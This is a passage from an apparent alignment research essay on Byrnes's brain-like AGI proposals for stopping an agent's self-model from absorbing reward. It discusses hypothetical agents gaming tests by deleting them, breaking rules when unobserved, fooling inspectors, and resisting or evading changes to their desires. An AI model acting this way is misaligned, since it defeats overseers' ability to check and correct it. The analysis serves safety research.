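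The larger weight on the act can also make the agent misbehave when it isn't thinking about itself. Suppose fixing the bug properly is worth 1.2. When the self-model is part of the thought, deleting the test is worth 1, so the agent fixes the bug. When the thought is only "delete the test", deleting it is worth 1.5, so the agent deletes it. If the self-model's value had been frozen at 0, the agent would have fixed the bug in both cases.

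Experience corrects some of this, because the agent is disappointed when it expects 1.5 and gets a reward of 1. But if the self-model is part of the agent's thought in only half the deletions, the weight on the act settles at about 1.25, which is still higher than the value of fixing the bug. If Byrnes is right that elaborate plans usually involve the self-model, the extra temptation would mostly affect quick, careless misdeeds.

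Engineers might be able to train the dislike instead of setting it by hand. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* explains that in the Rescorla–Wagner model, if cue A brings a reward but A and B together bring none, B's value becomes negative. So engineers could reward the agent for finishing early, withhold the reward whenever it finished early by breaking a rule, and freeze the resulting dislike. They would have to notice the rule-breaking to do this.

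### Locking a concept's value

Byrnes suggests preventing wireheading by freezing the reward signal's desirability at 0 (neutral). In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), he proposes that engineers wait until the AGI has learned a concept that the designers want it to care about, such as "human flourishing", then set that concept's value extremely high.

He compares this to someone you idolise telling you that the moon is awesome. You might then start collecting moon-themed trading cards and want to train as an astronaut, because both thoughts involve the moon.

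The AGI would still need other values, and Byrnes would let these keep changing. He thinks a real agent probably has to like useful steps, such as recharging its battery, for their own sake, although in principle it could recharge purely because it had worked out that this would eventually help people flourish. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he adds that the code would have to stop the chosen value from fading and any other value from becoming as strong. He has become more pessimistic about the plan since he proposed it.

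### Pausing some updates but not others

Engineers could also let a value change only in certain situations. Byrnes thinks human compassion may work this way and illustrates the idea with a thought experiment about a button.

An all-powerful being makes him an offer every day. On the first day, pressing a button would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV, so he presses it. The offers get worse, and by the tenth day the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, even though nobody would ever know. An AGI that kept earning rewards for small, undetected violations would probably move on to larger ones. Why doesn't he?

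Part of his answer is a conjecture about how the brain detects other people. Innate circuits respond to faces, voices and touch, and they train a second, learned detector. When nobody is there, the learned detector stops updating but still responds to thoughts about people. Compassion learned face to face can therefore survive even when a person gets away with something in private.

A similar rule for an AGI might let the value of a self-model feature change only when overseers have inspected what the agent did. Suppose the reward for deleting a test is 1 if nobody inspects the deletion and −1 if somebody does. The agent can tell whether anyone is inspecting, and it keeps deleting tests either way. Ordinary learning then gives "I break rules when it pays" a weight of 1/2 and "someone is checking" a weight of −2, so the agent learns to like breaking rules when nobody is looking.

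If the self-model feature learns only from inspected deletions, its weight ends up at −2. An untried misdeed that nobody will inspect is then worth −2 instead of 1/2. But the agent still values an uninspected deletion at 1, and the weight on the act itself rises to 3, so the agent is strongly tempted whenever the self-model is inactive. The protection also depends on the inspectors, because if the agent fools them and they reward it, the self-model feature absorbs that reward.

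Byrnes has since played down the link between paused updates and kindness. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he writes that the important part of the button story is that the human reward function responds to the belief that the aliens are happy. Pausing updates on its own produces things like phobias and risk aversion.

A fear of spiders shows how this can happen. The thought of a spider triggers a strong bodily reaction, and the brain treats that reaction as confirmation, so thousands of encounters with harmless spiders may not reduce the fear. An AGI with a frozen dislike of rule-breaking might similarly avoid it without caring about the people the rules protect.

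### Stopping all value learning at a set time

Early stopping is a standard technique in machine learning. A model often learns the real pattern in its data before it starts fitting the noise, so engineers stop training in between. With an AGI, designers would hope that early rewards teach it what they want and that only later rewards teach it to exploit loopholes.

Byrnes thinks this is too crude because the AGI may learn the loophole first. He compares "don't mislead people" with "don't get caught misleading people". Both require the AGI to model what someone else believes, so he doubts that the honest version is simpler. He expects an AGI to learn the dishonest version first, because people visibly get annoyed when they catch someone misleading them. In that case, there is no good time to stop the updates.

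He thinks the AGI must keep learning about the world to do anything important but could probably manage with limited value learning, so lost capability isn't his main objection. Planning ahead doesn't require new values, though forming useful habits does.

### Locking in the wrong value

If a freeze preserves a learned value, its effect depends on what the agent learned beforehand. Suppose the agent has fully learned to delete tests, so its self-model feature has a weight of 1/2. Overseers close the loophole, and over the next month the agent's failed attempts bring the weight back to 0. With the same training, the agent keeps a liking for rule-breaking if the engineers freeze the weight before that month, but not if they freeze it afterwards.

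Byrnes calls this problem path dependence. If an AGI's values keep following its reward function, people can at least study that function to try to work out what it would favour. If some values stop changing, the values the AGI ends up with can depend on the order of events, quirks of the learning algorithm and even the random numbers used at the start. He considers this a minor problem, and engineers can avoid it for any one feature by setting the value themselves.

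A freeze also preserves a bad value more firmly than a nearly closed credit gate does. If the self-model weight is frozen at 2/3 and the engineers then close both loopholes, the weight on each act falls to −2/3. The agent stops committing those two misdeeds but still values an untried one at 2/3.

Unfreezing the value wouldn't fix this. The agent now expects nothing from the two old misdeeds and gets nothing, so there is no error to learn from. The self-model weight would stay at 2/3 until the agent tried something new and it failed, or until the engineers reset it by hand.

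By then, the agent might not want them to. Byrnes expects an AGI with long-term goals to resist changes to its desires by default, because changed desires might not serve its current goals. It could avoid experiences that would change them, much as he avoids cigarettes so he won't get addicted. It could also hack into itself and change its own learning rates. A built-in way to freeze values would be convenient for such an agent. Its resistance would also help protect good values, but the engineers would need to know that the values were good.

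### When a concept changes its meaning

A frozen value stays attached to its feature even if the feature comes to mean something else, which Byrnes considers the main danger of pausing value updates. For example, "human flourishing" is a loose set of associations that new technology could separate. If people radically altered their bodies and minds, it might be unclear whether they still counted as flourishing humans.

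A person faced with this question could keep thinking and notice how each possibility felt. An AGI without human-like social instincts would have no such feelings to consult. Byrnes suggests it might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that start at a neutral value, and so become indifferent to what it previously cared about.

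The self-model has the same problem. Suppose the AGI learns the feature "I break rules when it benefits me" from office work, and later learns about unjust laws and unlawful orders. The feature might become active when the AGI considers refusing an unlawful order, and a frozen dislike of the feature would push it towards obeying. The feature might also stop activating when the AGI considers tampering with logs, if it came to think of the logs as its own notes.

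A feature's meaning may change, which is a good reason to freeze its value at 0 rather than at −0.5. A feature frozen at 0 adds nothing to any plan's value, whatever it comes to mean. If its meaning changes, the protection could end, but the frozen value couldn't turn into a new harmful motive.

Freezing the old feature at either 0 or −0.5 doesn't cover concepts that the AGI forms later, and a read mask has the same limitation. Suppose the AGI develops the self-description "I go after whatever gets measured", which is active during both misdeeds and free to gain value. If the old feature is frozen at 0, the new one absorbs 2/3, as if there were no freeze. If the old feature is frozen at −0.5, the new one absorbs 1, because it also has to offset the built-in dislike. In the second case, an untried misdeed has a value of 0.5 if it activates both features and 1 if it activates only the new one.

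Learning can get around a partial freeze. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's language model, misalignment returned even with the later layers frozen. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* wonders whether there is any general solution other than freezing both the values and their underlying representations.

Byrnes now leans towards letting values keep updating. He thinks continued updates would eventually teach the AGI to exploit flaws in its reward, while stopping them would leave it with values whose meaning shifts. He prefers the first risk, partly because people already face it and partly because an AGI could use foresight to protect the values it cares about. But this dilemma concerns an AGI's basic sense of good and bad. Freezing a few character features at 0 is a much smaller intervention, and the AGI could keep learning nearly all of its other values.

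### Representational drift

The pattern of activity that represents a concept can change while the concept keeps its meaning. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. It matters for freezing because a frozen weight is attached to particular parts of a network, and those parts might not keep representing the same thing.

*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) analysed recordings from mice running through a virtual maze they had already learned. A weighted sum of activity in the parietal cortex, the same kind of calculation as Byrnes's value function, estimated a mouse's position with an average error of about 47 centimetres, compared with about 1.5 metres for guessing.

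But weights fitted on one day worked less and less well on more distant days, although the mice behaved much the same. Of the neurons that responded strongly to particular places, 60% changed their preferred place within two weeks and 80% within 30 days. A single set of weights fitted to many days at once worked fairly well, but clearly less well than weights fitted to each day. Changing the weights by roughly 12–25% per session recovered most of the lost accuracy, and a simple error-correcting rule like the one in the small model could make these changes.

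If an AGI's world model drifted like this, stopping all value learning could gradually scramble everything the agent wanted. Freezing one feature's value would do less damage, but the freeze could end up protecting the wrong thing.

A fixed readout can also work well for months and then fail. Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, studied two people with paralysis who moved a computer cursor using brain implants and fixed decoders. For one of them, the typical error in the cursor's direction was 26.8° over the first three months and 88.4° after that. Random movement would give about 90°. Shifting electrodes and tissue reactions can contribute to such failures, as well as drift in the brain.

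*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes theories that attribute drift to continued learning, including one in which drift is an unavoidable result of storing new memories. If continued learning does cause drift, an AGI that never stops learning might drift too, even though it has no electrodes to shift.

Other evidence is more reassuring. Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues (2023), in *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex*, found that mouse prefrontal neurons' responses to smells that predicted reward were preserved across days. Those responses are closer than maze position to what a value function needs. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* also suggests that changes in how easily neurons fire could make an experimenter's decoder fail while the brain's own readout keeps working.

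If the feature drifted, engineers could try to move the frozen value with it. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, simulated a readout that was given the true stimulus only on the first day. After that, it inferred what each neuron represented from which neurons were active together. It performed better when a few neurons changed abruptly than when all of them changed slightly, and recordings from mice contained sudden jumps. It is unknown whether brains use a method like this.

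Engineers could use the same approach to find the feature "I break rules when it pays" again each day without relying on reward. But a readout's only input is neural activity, which isn't always enough to distinguish a change in the representation from a change in the world, as Micou and O'Leary also describe. If the feature suddenly became active more often, its meaning might have changed, or the AGI might have started breaking more rules.

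A warning system may be easier to build. Pun and colleagues compared current brain activity with activity from when the decoder worked well, without using information about where the person wanted the cursor to go. The resulting score correlated with the cursor's errors, at 0.93 and 0.72 for the two people. Engineers could use a similar score for an AGI to decide when to recheck a frozen feature.

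### A self-model that goes out of date

Freezing the representation as well would keep the self-model from drifting, but the agent itself would still change. Suppose engineers freeze the self-model when the AGI can't edit its monitoring software, and a later update gives it that ability. The frozen self-model would still contain "I can't change the monitoring software". The AGI therefore wouldn't plan to change the software, but it could run a clean-up script that deletes part of it, having wrongly predicted that the deletion would fail.

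Alzheimer's disease offers a partial human parallel to a frozen self-model. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) reviews evidence that many patients keep a stable but outdated picture of themselves because they can't add new information to it. In one study, patients judged their memory more accurately just after a test, but an hour later their estimates were as inaccurate as before it. Researchers have linked this lack of awareness to dangerous behaviour.

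The patients overestimate themselves because their abilities have declined, whereas an AGI with a frozen self-model would underestimate itself as it improved. The patients also have other impairments that could contribute to the danger. Still, an agent that misjudges its abilities will make bad predictions about the results of its actions.

Those bad predictions would also undermine the freeze, because the world model would tend to learn a more accurate self-model from other features. The AGI might represent itself as "the process that runs on this server", with up-to-date abilities and habits, and the value function could freely attach reward to that description.

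It therefore seems better to freeze only the values of a few character features and let the self-model keep learning. However, engineers would have to keep finding those features as the AGI learned.

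## What is lost if the self-model cannot carry reward?

The learning rule that can make an agent like breaking rules can also make it like being honest. Suppose an AGI earns a reward of 1 for admitting a mistake in its code, and another reward of 1 for reporting a test result it could have hidden. If the self-model feature "I am honest" is active both times, each act gets a weight of 1/3 and the feature gets a weight of 2/3, just as with two misdeeds. Later, the AGI finds a security flaw that nobody else knows about. It has never reported one before, but reporting this one has a value of 2/3 because that would be honest.

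If engineers bar "I am honest" or freeze its value at 0, reporting the flaw has a value of 0, so the agent will keep quiet if doing so brings even a small advantage. This is probably the best argument against all three levers, because nobody can reward an agent in advance for every honest act it will need to perform.

Dislike spreads in the same way. If overseers catch two kinds of lie and give each a reward of −1, "I am a liar" ends up with a weight of −2/3. That weight makes an untried kind of lie unattractive too, and a mask would remove this protection.

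How much the levers cost depends on what the agent has earned reward for. Suppose it has learned ten kinds of honest act and two kinds of misdeed, each paying 1:

| Design | Value of an untried honest act | Value of an untried misdeed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Credit gate of 0.1 on both traits | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Read mask, or both values frozen at 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now the agent has to choose between an honest act and a misdeed, both new to it, and the misdeed saves effort worth 0.3. It chooses the misdeed with no protection, by 0.97 to 0.91, and with a mask, by 0.3 to 0. With the gate, it chooses the honest act, by 0.50 to 0.47. The gate helps here because a trait's value levels off as rewarded acts accumulate, so without a gate two misdeeds give their trait nearly three-quarters of the value that ten honest acts give theirs. But if the agent had earned reward for as many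 kinds of misdeed as honest act, no gate that treated both traits alike would favour honesty.

### Pride in being honest

Byrnes thinks something like this matters a great deal in people. In 2025, he proposed that the human reward function includes "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when someone they like or admire thinks well of them, and bad when that person thinks badly of them. It is strongest face to face, but imagining the other person's reaction also triggers it faintly. Byrnes suspects that many people imagine such reactions thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing, and that the resulting feeling is what we sometimes call pride.

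In 2026, Byrnes gave the example of Alex, who admires Hugh and would love his approval. Hugh prizes honesty, so Alex could get that approval by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the plan immediately feels bad. That pushes him to drop it, even if he is sure the real Hugh would never find out. Byrnes allows that other motives can still outweigh that feeling.

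In the small model, each moment of pride is a reward that arrives while "I am honest" is active, so that feature gains value. A mask would not remove the pride, which comes from the reward function. But the value function could no longer learn to expect pride from the self-description, so Alex would have to learn the appeal of each honest act separately.

Long projects might also become harder. Byrnes argues that someone who saves for three months to buy a car usually feels proud of saving from the first day, so they aren't enduring something unpleasant for a later benefit. An agent without pride would have to rely on the thought of the car to motivate it.

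Byrnes suggests that some sociopaths show what people are like when Approval Reward is very weak. One described having no anchor to her sense of self, so she could present herself in almost any way she wanted. This is one person's self-description, but it is a worrying hint of what an AGI might be like if its character features carried no value.

Approval Reward is still a hypothesis, and nobody has identified the brain cells that Byrnes thinks produce it. He doesn't expect an AGI based on reinforcement learning to have it unless programmers write it into the reward function, which nobody knows how to do. If a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule, Byrnes expects the robot to end up wanting people to notice it following rules. It would take no pride in following them and would be willing to deceive.

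Even a faithful copy of human Approval Reward might not work in an AGI, because the AGI would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people. Byrnes has strong concerns that it would fail, though he knows of no proof that it must. He also blames Approval Reward for making people flatter others, seek credit and hide mistakes, and it can make them proud of being ruthless if they admire ruthless people.

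### "Helper" and "cheater"

In an experiment by Grusec and Redler (1980), adults praised children who had shared, either for being helpful people or for doing a helpful thing. At around age eight, children praised for their character helped more on later occasions than those praised for the act. This is the closest human parallel to a self-model feature gaining value from a good act, but one old experiment is weak evidence.

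More evidence comes from a study of cheating. Bryan, Adams and Monin, in *When Cheating Would Make You a Cheater*, asked 53 people at Stanford to think of a number from 1 to 10, then offered them $5 if it was even. Of those who had been told that the study was about how common "cheating" is, 52% claimed an even number, compared with 23% of those who had been told about "cheaters" instead. According to Krakovsky (2012), people think of an even number about 23% of the time when no money is at stake.

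In another of their experiments, 99 people recruited through Facebook each flipped a coin ten times in private and earned $1 for every head they reported. Honest reports should have averaged 5 heads. Those who read nothing about cheating reported 6.31 on average, those who read "Please don't cheat" reported 6.22, and those who read "Please don't be a cheater" reported 5.23.

Monin told Krakovsky that this is unlikely to be simple priming, in which a word nudges people to act in line with it, because the word "cheater" should then have led to more cheating. A better explanation is that people dislike the idea of being a cheater, and the noun makes them think of themselves as they decide. In the small model, the noun activates a self-model feature that already has a negative weight. An agent with that feature masked would have no such reason to respond more strongly to "don't be a cheater"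 than to "don't cheat".

The effect has been replicated, but it may be small. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, calculated that the coin experiment needed at least 174 participants even if its effect was as large as it appeared. They fixed their methods in advance, repeated the experiment with 768 people in Japan, and got the same result. FORRT's online replication record, *When cheating would make you a cheater*, lists one other attempt, five experiments by Savir and Gamliel (2018), which also replicated the effect but found it to be small overall.

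A related finding held up much worse when replicated. An influential 2008 paper reported that reminding people of moral rules reduced cheating. FORRT's *The Dishonesty of Honest People* describes 19 replications with a total of 4,674 people, in which those who got a moral reminder claimed to have solved very slightly more puzzles than those who didn't. So the evidence supports wording about the self, but not moral reminders in general.

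Similar wording can encourage good behaviour. Bryan, Master and Walton (2014), in *“Helping” Versus “Being a Helper”*, studied 149 children aged three to six. An adult told some of them that "some children choose to help" and others that "some children choose to be helpers" (UC San Diego, *Want a Young Child to “Help” or “Be a Helper”?*). While the children played, the adult gave them four chances to stop and help, for instance by picking up spilled crayons. The children who had heard "helpers" helped significantly more. Those who had heard "help" helped no more than children who had heard nothing about helping.

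But failure can spread through the self-model as well. Foster-Hanson, Cimpian and colleagues (2018), in *Asking Children to “Be Helpers” Can Backfire After Setbacks*, tested 139 children aged four and five. The researchers arranged for some of the children to fail, as Young (2018) describes in *Growth mindset doesn’t only apply to learning*. When a child agreed to put away a box, ping pong balls poured out of its loose bottom, and a toy truck fell apart when the child picked it up. Afterwards, children who had heard "be a helper" were less likely than those who had heard "help" to volunteer for two demanding tasks, and more likely to do an easy one.

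The small model gives a similar result. Suppose the agent has learned two honest acts, and "I am honest" has a weight of 2/3. It then reports a security flaw several times without reward. The disappointment splits between the new act and the self-model feature, whose weight falls to 1/3, so every other untried honest act loses half its value even though honesty went unrewarded in only one setting.

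Bryan, Adams and Monin raise a further risk, which they didn't test. Someone who hears "don't be a cheater" and cheats anyway might come to see themselves as a cheater, and cheat more in future. The small model is consistent with this, since a self-model feature absorbs reward only when it is part of the thought. Making an agent think about its character might therefore prevent some misdeeds but make the rest more damaging.

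These experiments mostly show that people's existing feelings about a kind of person affect what they do next, not that rewarding an act changes those feelings for long. So they are better evidence about what would be lost with a read mask than with a credit gate.

### The labelling dilemma

To let the self-model learn only from good acts, engineers could build a monitor that recognises misbehaviour. They could then block rewards for misbehaviour from updating the self-model, while still allowing other rewards to do so.

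But blocking only the credit for misbehaviour looks either unnecessary or impossible. If the monitor could detect misbehaviour when the reward arrived, engineers could withhold the reward. The agent then wouldn't learn to delete tests, and there would be nothing for the self-model to absorb. If engineers can't tell which rewards are for misbehaviour, they have to block credit for good and bad acts alike.

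This leaves out monitors that are somewhat reliable. Suppose a monitor flags every deleted test, including obsolete ones that the agent was right to delete. If engineers withhold the reward each time, the agent stops tidying up obsolete tests. If they only close the gate, the agent still learns to tidy up and loses only a small contribution to its good opinion of careful work. It also still learns to delete failing tests, but that is a narrow fault. A false alarm does much less harm when it closes a gate than when it cancels a reward, so engineers could act on weaker suspicions.

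### Misbehaviour found later

Overseers may also discover misbehaviour weeks after they have rewarded it. They could then replay the agent's stored memories of the misdeeds with a corrected reward. When the agent in the small model has two misdeeds, this replay removes all the absorbed value if the overseers find both, but only half if they find one and the agent keeps earning reward from the other.

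By then, however, the agent has liked breaking rules for weeks. A safer design would let the acts gain value at once but withhold the self-model's share until an audit had cleared the episode. This avoids the dilemma because the label, though too late to stop the reward, still arrives in time to keep the self-model from absorbing it. Engineers could instead delay all value learning until the audit, but the agent would then be slow to form any useful habit.

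The audits would have to happen while the agent is still learning. Suppose the agent fully learns the value of two honest acts before anyone checks them, so each act has a weight of 1. Replaying the episodes afterwards would add nothing to the weight of "I am honest", because the acts already predict the whole reward, which is the "finders keepers" effect again.

Storing the original prediction errors and applying those instead would add 1 to the self-model weight for each act, bringing it to 2, so the agent would expect 3 from acts that give a reward of 1. If each later correction also waits until the agent has fully relearned the acts, the self-model weight swings to −2, then to 6, and the swings keep growing. With a learning rate of 0.1, an audit after every five rewards for each act prevents this, and the weights settle at the usual 1/3 and 2/3.

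### Blocking only the riskiest work

Engineers might know which kinds of work have unreliable rewards even if they can't judge each action. For example, they might distrust automated tests but trust people who check the agent's written reports line by line. They could then block credit to the self-model during coding and allow it during report writing.

This works very well in the small model. If the agent learns two misdeeds while coding and two honest acts while writing reports, an untried misdeed is worth 0 and an untried honest act is worth 2/3, even in coding. But if the agent gets away with a single kind of misdeed in its reports, the value of "I break rules when it pays" rises to 1/2.

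The rewards that engineers trust most will tend to come from work that people check carefully, so the agent may also learn "I am honest when someone is checking", which fits its experience just as well as "I am honest". If both features are active for the two honest acts, each ends up with a weight of 0.4. An untried honest act then has a value of 0.8 when someone is checking and only 0.4 when nobody is. That is still better than 0, but the protection is weaker when nobody is checking, which is when overseers need it most.

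### Traits that can only lose value

Engineers could also let self-model features lose value but never gain it, which is the extreme form of a credit gate that favours losses. The feature "I break rules when it pays" would start at 0, and its value could only fall, however many misdeeds earned reward. Punishment for some misdeeds would still put the agent off others. Engineers wouldn't need to label any rewards.

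They couldn't apply this rule to good traits, though, because rewards vary. Suppose an honest act brings a reward of 2 one day and 0 the next, for an average of 1. The agent has already learned this average, with a weight of 1 on the act and 0 on "I am honest". Each day without reward lowers both weights, but each day with reward raises only the weight on the act. After 20 days without reward, "I am honest" has a weight below −1.5. The agent would then avoid new kinds of honest act, although honesty has brought positive reward on average.

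So engineers would have to restrict the rule to bad traits, which means labelling traits instead of rewards. This is probably easier, since each trait needs only one label while rewards keep arriving. But a mixed trait like "I'm resourceful" has no correct label. Like a built-in dislike, the rule also leaves the agent more tempted when it isn't thinking about itself.

Engineers might try the opposite rule for good traits and let "I am honest" gain value but never lose it. This would protect the trait from setbacks like those in the "helper" experiment. But the same fluctuations would now raise its value above 1.5 and keep raising it, giving the agent a strong incentive to think of whatever it was doing as honest.

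### Gates that need no label

Suppose a gate is meant to protect the agent without anyone labelling rewards or traits. If it responds only to timing, activation and the size of the prediction error, it can't distinguish good traits from bad ones in the small model. Swapping "I am honest" with "I break rules when it pays" leaves every equation unchanged, so the gate affects both traits in the same way.

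The gate would have to rely on some way that good and bad acts differ in practice. Cheating might produce unusually large and sudden rewards, for instance, so the gate could close whenever a reward was surprisingly high. But an honest breakthrough can be just as surprising, and an agent that cheated a little at a time would get past the gate.

Approval Reward suggests a more promising difference. Alex doesn't need anyone to label his plans, because he can imagine what Hugh would think of them. Similarly, an AGI's gate could open only when its model of a trusted person predicted that the person would approve of what it was doing. The agent would then supply the label itself, even when nobody was watching.

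The gate would then be only as good as the agent's picture of that person. Hugh may have no opinion on a plan that involves technology he has never heard of. If the imagined Hugh gradually becomes more lenient than the real one, nothing in the design corrects the error. The agent might also stop consulting him. Byrnes points out that people can escape disapproval by not thinking about the person who disapproves, or by deciding that the person is unimportant or an enemy.

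## Can the self-model steer behaviour without receiving any credit?

Even if engineers stopped every self-model feature from gaining value, the self-model would still affect what the agent does. The world model has to generate a plan and predict its results before the value function can score it, and those predictions depend partly on what the agent is like.

Suppose a read mask hides the agent's character from its value function. The agent has learned to like "the task is finished", which has a weight of 1. Fixing a bug properly will probably finish the task today, so that feature's activation, and therefore the plan's value, is 0.6. Deleting the failing test would also finish the task, unless someone objects. If the self-model contains "I'm usually caught", the activation for deleting the test is 0.3, so the agent fixes the bug. If it contains "I usually get away with this", that activation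 is 0.9, so the agent deletes the test.

The self-model has a weight of 0 in both cases, so this isn't absorption, and the agent places no value on being a rule-breaker. It wants to finish the task and has a belief about the easiest way to do that. The mask is designed to leave such beliefs alone, because an agent without them would plan badly.

The self-model can also affect which plans come to mind. An agent that thinks of itself as someone who looks for loopholes may think of a loophole first. If it acts on the first plan worth more than 0.5, it will take a loophole worth 0.55 before it thinks of a proper fix worth 0.7.

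### Can beliefs about "my goals" take over?

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong argued that this influence could grow until the self-model did most of the steering. Because the value function is crude and the world model is much better at working out whether an unfamiliar plan makes sense, the value function might come to rely on the world model's judgement of what serves "my goals".

The commenter imagined this happening gradually. The agent asks itself what its goals are, and the answer helps it find a better plan, so asking the question gains value. Checking whether a plan really serves those goals gains value for the same reason. If these judgements predict reward better than the value function's own estimates do, learning will shift the value function towards them. The agent's beliefs about what it wants would then steer its behaviour, and these could differ from what its reward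 function favours.

Byrnes replied that a weighted sum doesn't trust or understand anything. "This serves my goals" is a feature like any other, and it motivates the agent only if past reward has given it value. He could define "my utility" as the fraction of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons, but he wouldn't care about increasing it. Similarly, someone who has never taken heroin can know that it would feel extremely good without craving it.

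The commenter then gave the example of choosing between two plans for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. The choice seems to depend on which plan the world model predicts will reduce the risk more, so the commenter asked what the value function contributes. Byrnes answered that it makes a low risk seem good and a high risk seem bad. Without that valuation, the prediction would give no reason to choose either plan.

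The commenter also imagined a student whose training had rewarded careful reasoning. Careful reasoning would feel good whatever the student used it for, so it could serve almost any goal. Byrnes objected that learning doesn't stop at graduation, so the reasoning would lose its value if it no longer brought reward. A graduate may keep a teacher's ideals for years, but Byrnes thinks this is because imagining the admired teacher's approval keeps producing reward.

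The commenter conceded that the student example was unrealistic for this reason. They had already accepted that the world model, rather than the value function, predicts whether a plan will work, and that people's motivation for long projects is probably mostly social. But they still thought that the most impressive long-term planning depends mainly on the world model's estimates of what serves a goal. Byrnes agrees that a concept like "high expected utility" could gain a lot of value, but disputes that what counts as high utility could become independent of reward.

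### How quickly would reward correct a mistake?

In the small model, relying on the self-model's judgement is another case of absorption. If the feature "this serves my goals" is active during ten kinds of rewarded plan, it ends up with a weight of 0.91. Any untried plan that activates it then starts with a value of 0.91, whatever the agent believes its goals to be. Byrnes is right that this value has to come from reward, but the world model determines when the feature is active, and it could activate the feature wrongly in a new situation.

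Suppose the agent is mistaken about its goals, so its new plans earn no reward, and it has a safe alternative worth 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, it gives up on the first bad plan after two attempts. "This serves my goals" still has a weight of 0.75, so the agent tries a second bad plan, then a third and a fourth. After five failures in total, the weight is 0.54 and the agent chooses the safe alternative over any untried plan.

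That's fairly quick, and it supports Byrnes's point about continual learning. It is less reassuring if the first bad plan does permanent damage. Reward also corrects a mistake only if it leads to less reward than expected. If the agent's idea of its goals leads it to cheat, and cheating earns at least as much reward as expected, nothing lowers the weight.

The commenter's argument also matters for inspecting such an agent. Engineers who looked only at the value function would find a large weight on "this serves my goals", but they could predict very little about what the agent would do without also knowing what it believed its goals were.

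A read mask weakens both sides' arguments. If the mask covers the feature "this serves my goals", the value function can't rely on that feature, which blocks the commenter's route in its simplest form. But the feature "this plan will work" doesn't describe the agent and would be active for many of the same plans, so it could gain the value instead.

Byrnes's reassurance that reward keeps correcting the weights doesn't apply to a masked feature, which has no weight to correct. If the self-model contains a mistaken idea of the agent's goals that affects which plans come to mind, reward can't make that idea less attractive. The world model may still correct it by learning to predict events better. But if "I usually get away with this" is true, better predictions will only confirm it.

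The whole argument assumes that wanting and predicting are separate. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo explores an alternative in which a goal is the same type of thing as a world model, but represents how the agent wants the world to be. The idea draws on predictive processing, a theory that treats goals partly as predictions of one's own actions. If an AGI worked this way, believing "I'm the kind of agent that breaks rules" might lead it to break rules simply because it predicted that it would, and a mask on a separate value function would not prevent this. Ngo describes the idea as still fairly undeveloped, and Byrnes considers the distinction between expecting and wanting to be common sense.

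### Why an agent would protect what it wants

An agent that can predict its own behaviour can also predict what would happen if its desires changed. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes explains why this gives the agent a reason to keep its current desires. Wanting something mainly makes you more likely to get it, so an agent that wants to cure cancer will also want to keep wanting that until it succeeds.

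The self-model needs no value of its own for this to happen. Suppose "cancer is cured" has a weight of 1. In the world model's predictions, it has an activation of 0.8 if the agent keeps working on a cure and 0.2 if the agent loses interest. Keeping the desire is then worth 0.8 and losing it is worth 0.2. Masking, gating or freezing the agent's character features would not change either value, because all the value is on the cure.

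Byrnes gives the example of someone leading a nuclear disarmament project that will take years and is going well. Somebody offers them a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave them blissfully content with the world as it is. They refuse because they want the project to succeed and know they would stop working on it if they accepted.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler dispute that rationality requires this. They argue that an agent doesn't fail to pursue its goal by abandoning it, because afterwards it no longer has that goal, so there is no moment at which it is irrational.

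That may be right about rationality, but it is little reassurance about an agent built on Byrnes's plan. Such an agent uses its current weights to score the option of changing its desires. If those weights favour a cure, giving up on the cure scores badly, whether or not it would be irrational. Southan and colleagues' claim is also compatible with agents usually keeping their goals, since keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it.

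### Deliberate incomplete exploration

In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying new actions and getting into new situations. Byrnes calls it "deliberate incomplete exploration" when an agent avoids some of these because it foresees that they would change what it wants. His refusal to try cigarettes is an example. A capable self-model makes this easier, because the agent has to predict how a reward would affect it.

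This can be good or bad for the designers. An agent that likes being honest might refuse to cheat even once, in case it came to like cheating. In the small model, that would work perfectly, because an agent that never cheats never gets the reward that would make cheating attractive. But an agent that already likes breaking rules has the same kind of reason to avoid experiences that would make it stop liking that. As *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* points out, this kind of avoidance always looks good to the agent doing it, since otherwise it wouldn't do it.

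A read mask could remove a good reason for the agent to protect its own character. If the agent can't value being honest, it has no direct reason to stay honest. It could still want to stay honest because it expected honesty to lead to something else it valued, but it would drop that aim if its prediction changed. The agent would still protect its desires about outcomes, such as finishing tasks, as well as it did before.

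An agent may also find it harder to protect its motives than to avoid particular acts. The pessimist raises this problem in a dialogue Byrnes wrote between his optimistic and pessimistic sides. Suppose an agent says things because it believes them, and gets rewarded for saying them. Sooner or later it will say something it only 95% believes and get the same reward, and later it will try 90%. If the reward depends only on what the agent says, it will gradually come to value saying whatever gets rewarded instead of being sincere. Making sure you never say anything with slightly less conviction than usual is much harder than deciding never to smoke.

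### Why the tendency is not inevitable

Byrnes calls an agent's tendency to protect its desires a very strong default, but not an inevitable one. An agent that cares about the distant future can also have desires that could lead it to accept changes to what it wants, or even seek them out. People are suspicious of brainwashing, and a radical teenager may dread becoming conservative in old age. Yet people are often glad that their desires changed, and describe themselves as older and wiser. Byrnes admits that a cynic could call this a rationalisation of changes people had no choice about.

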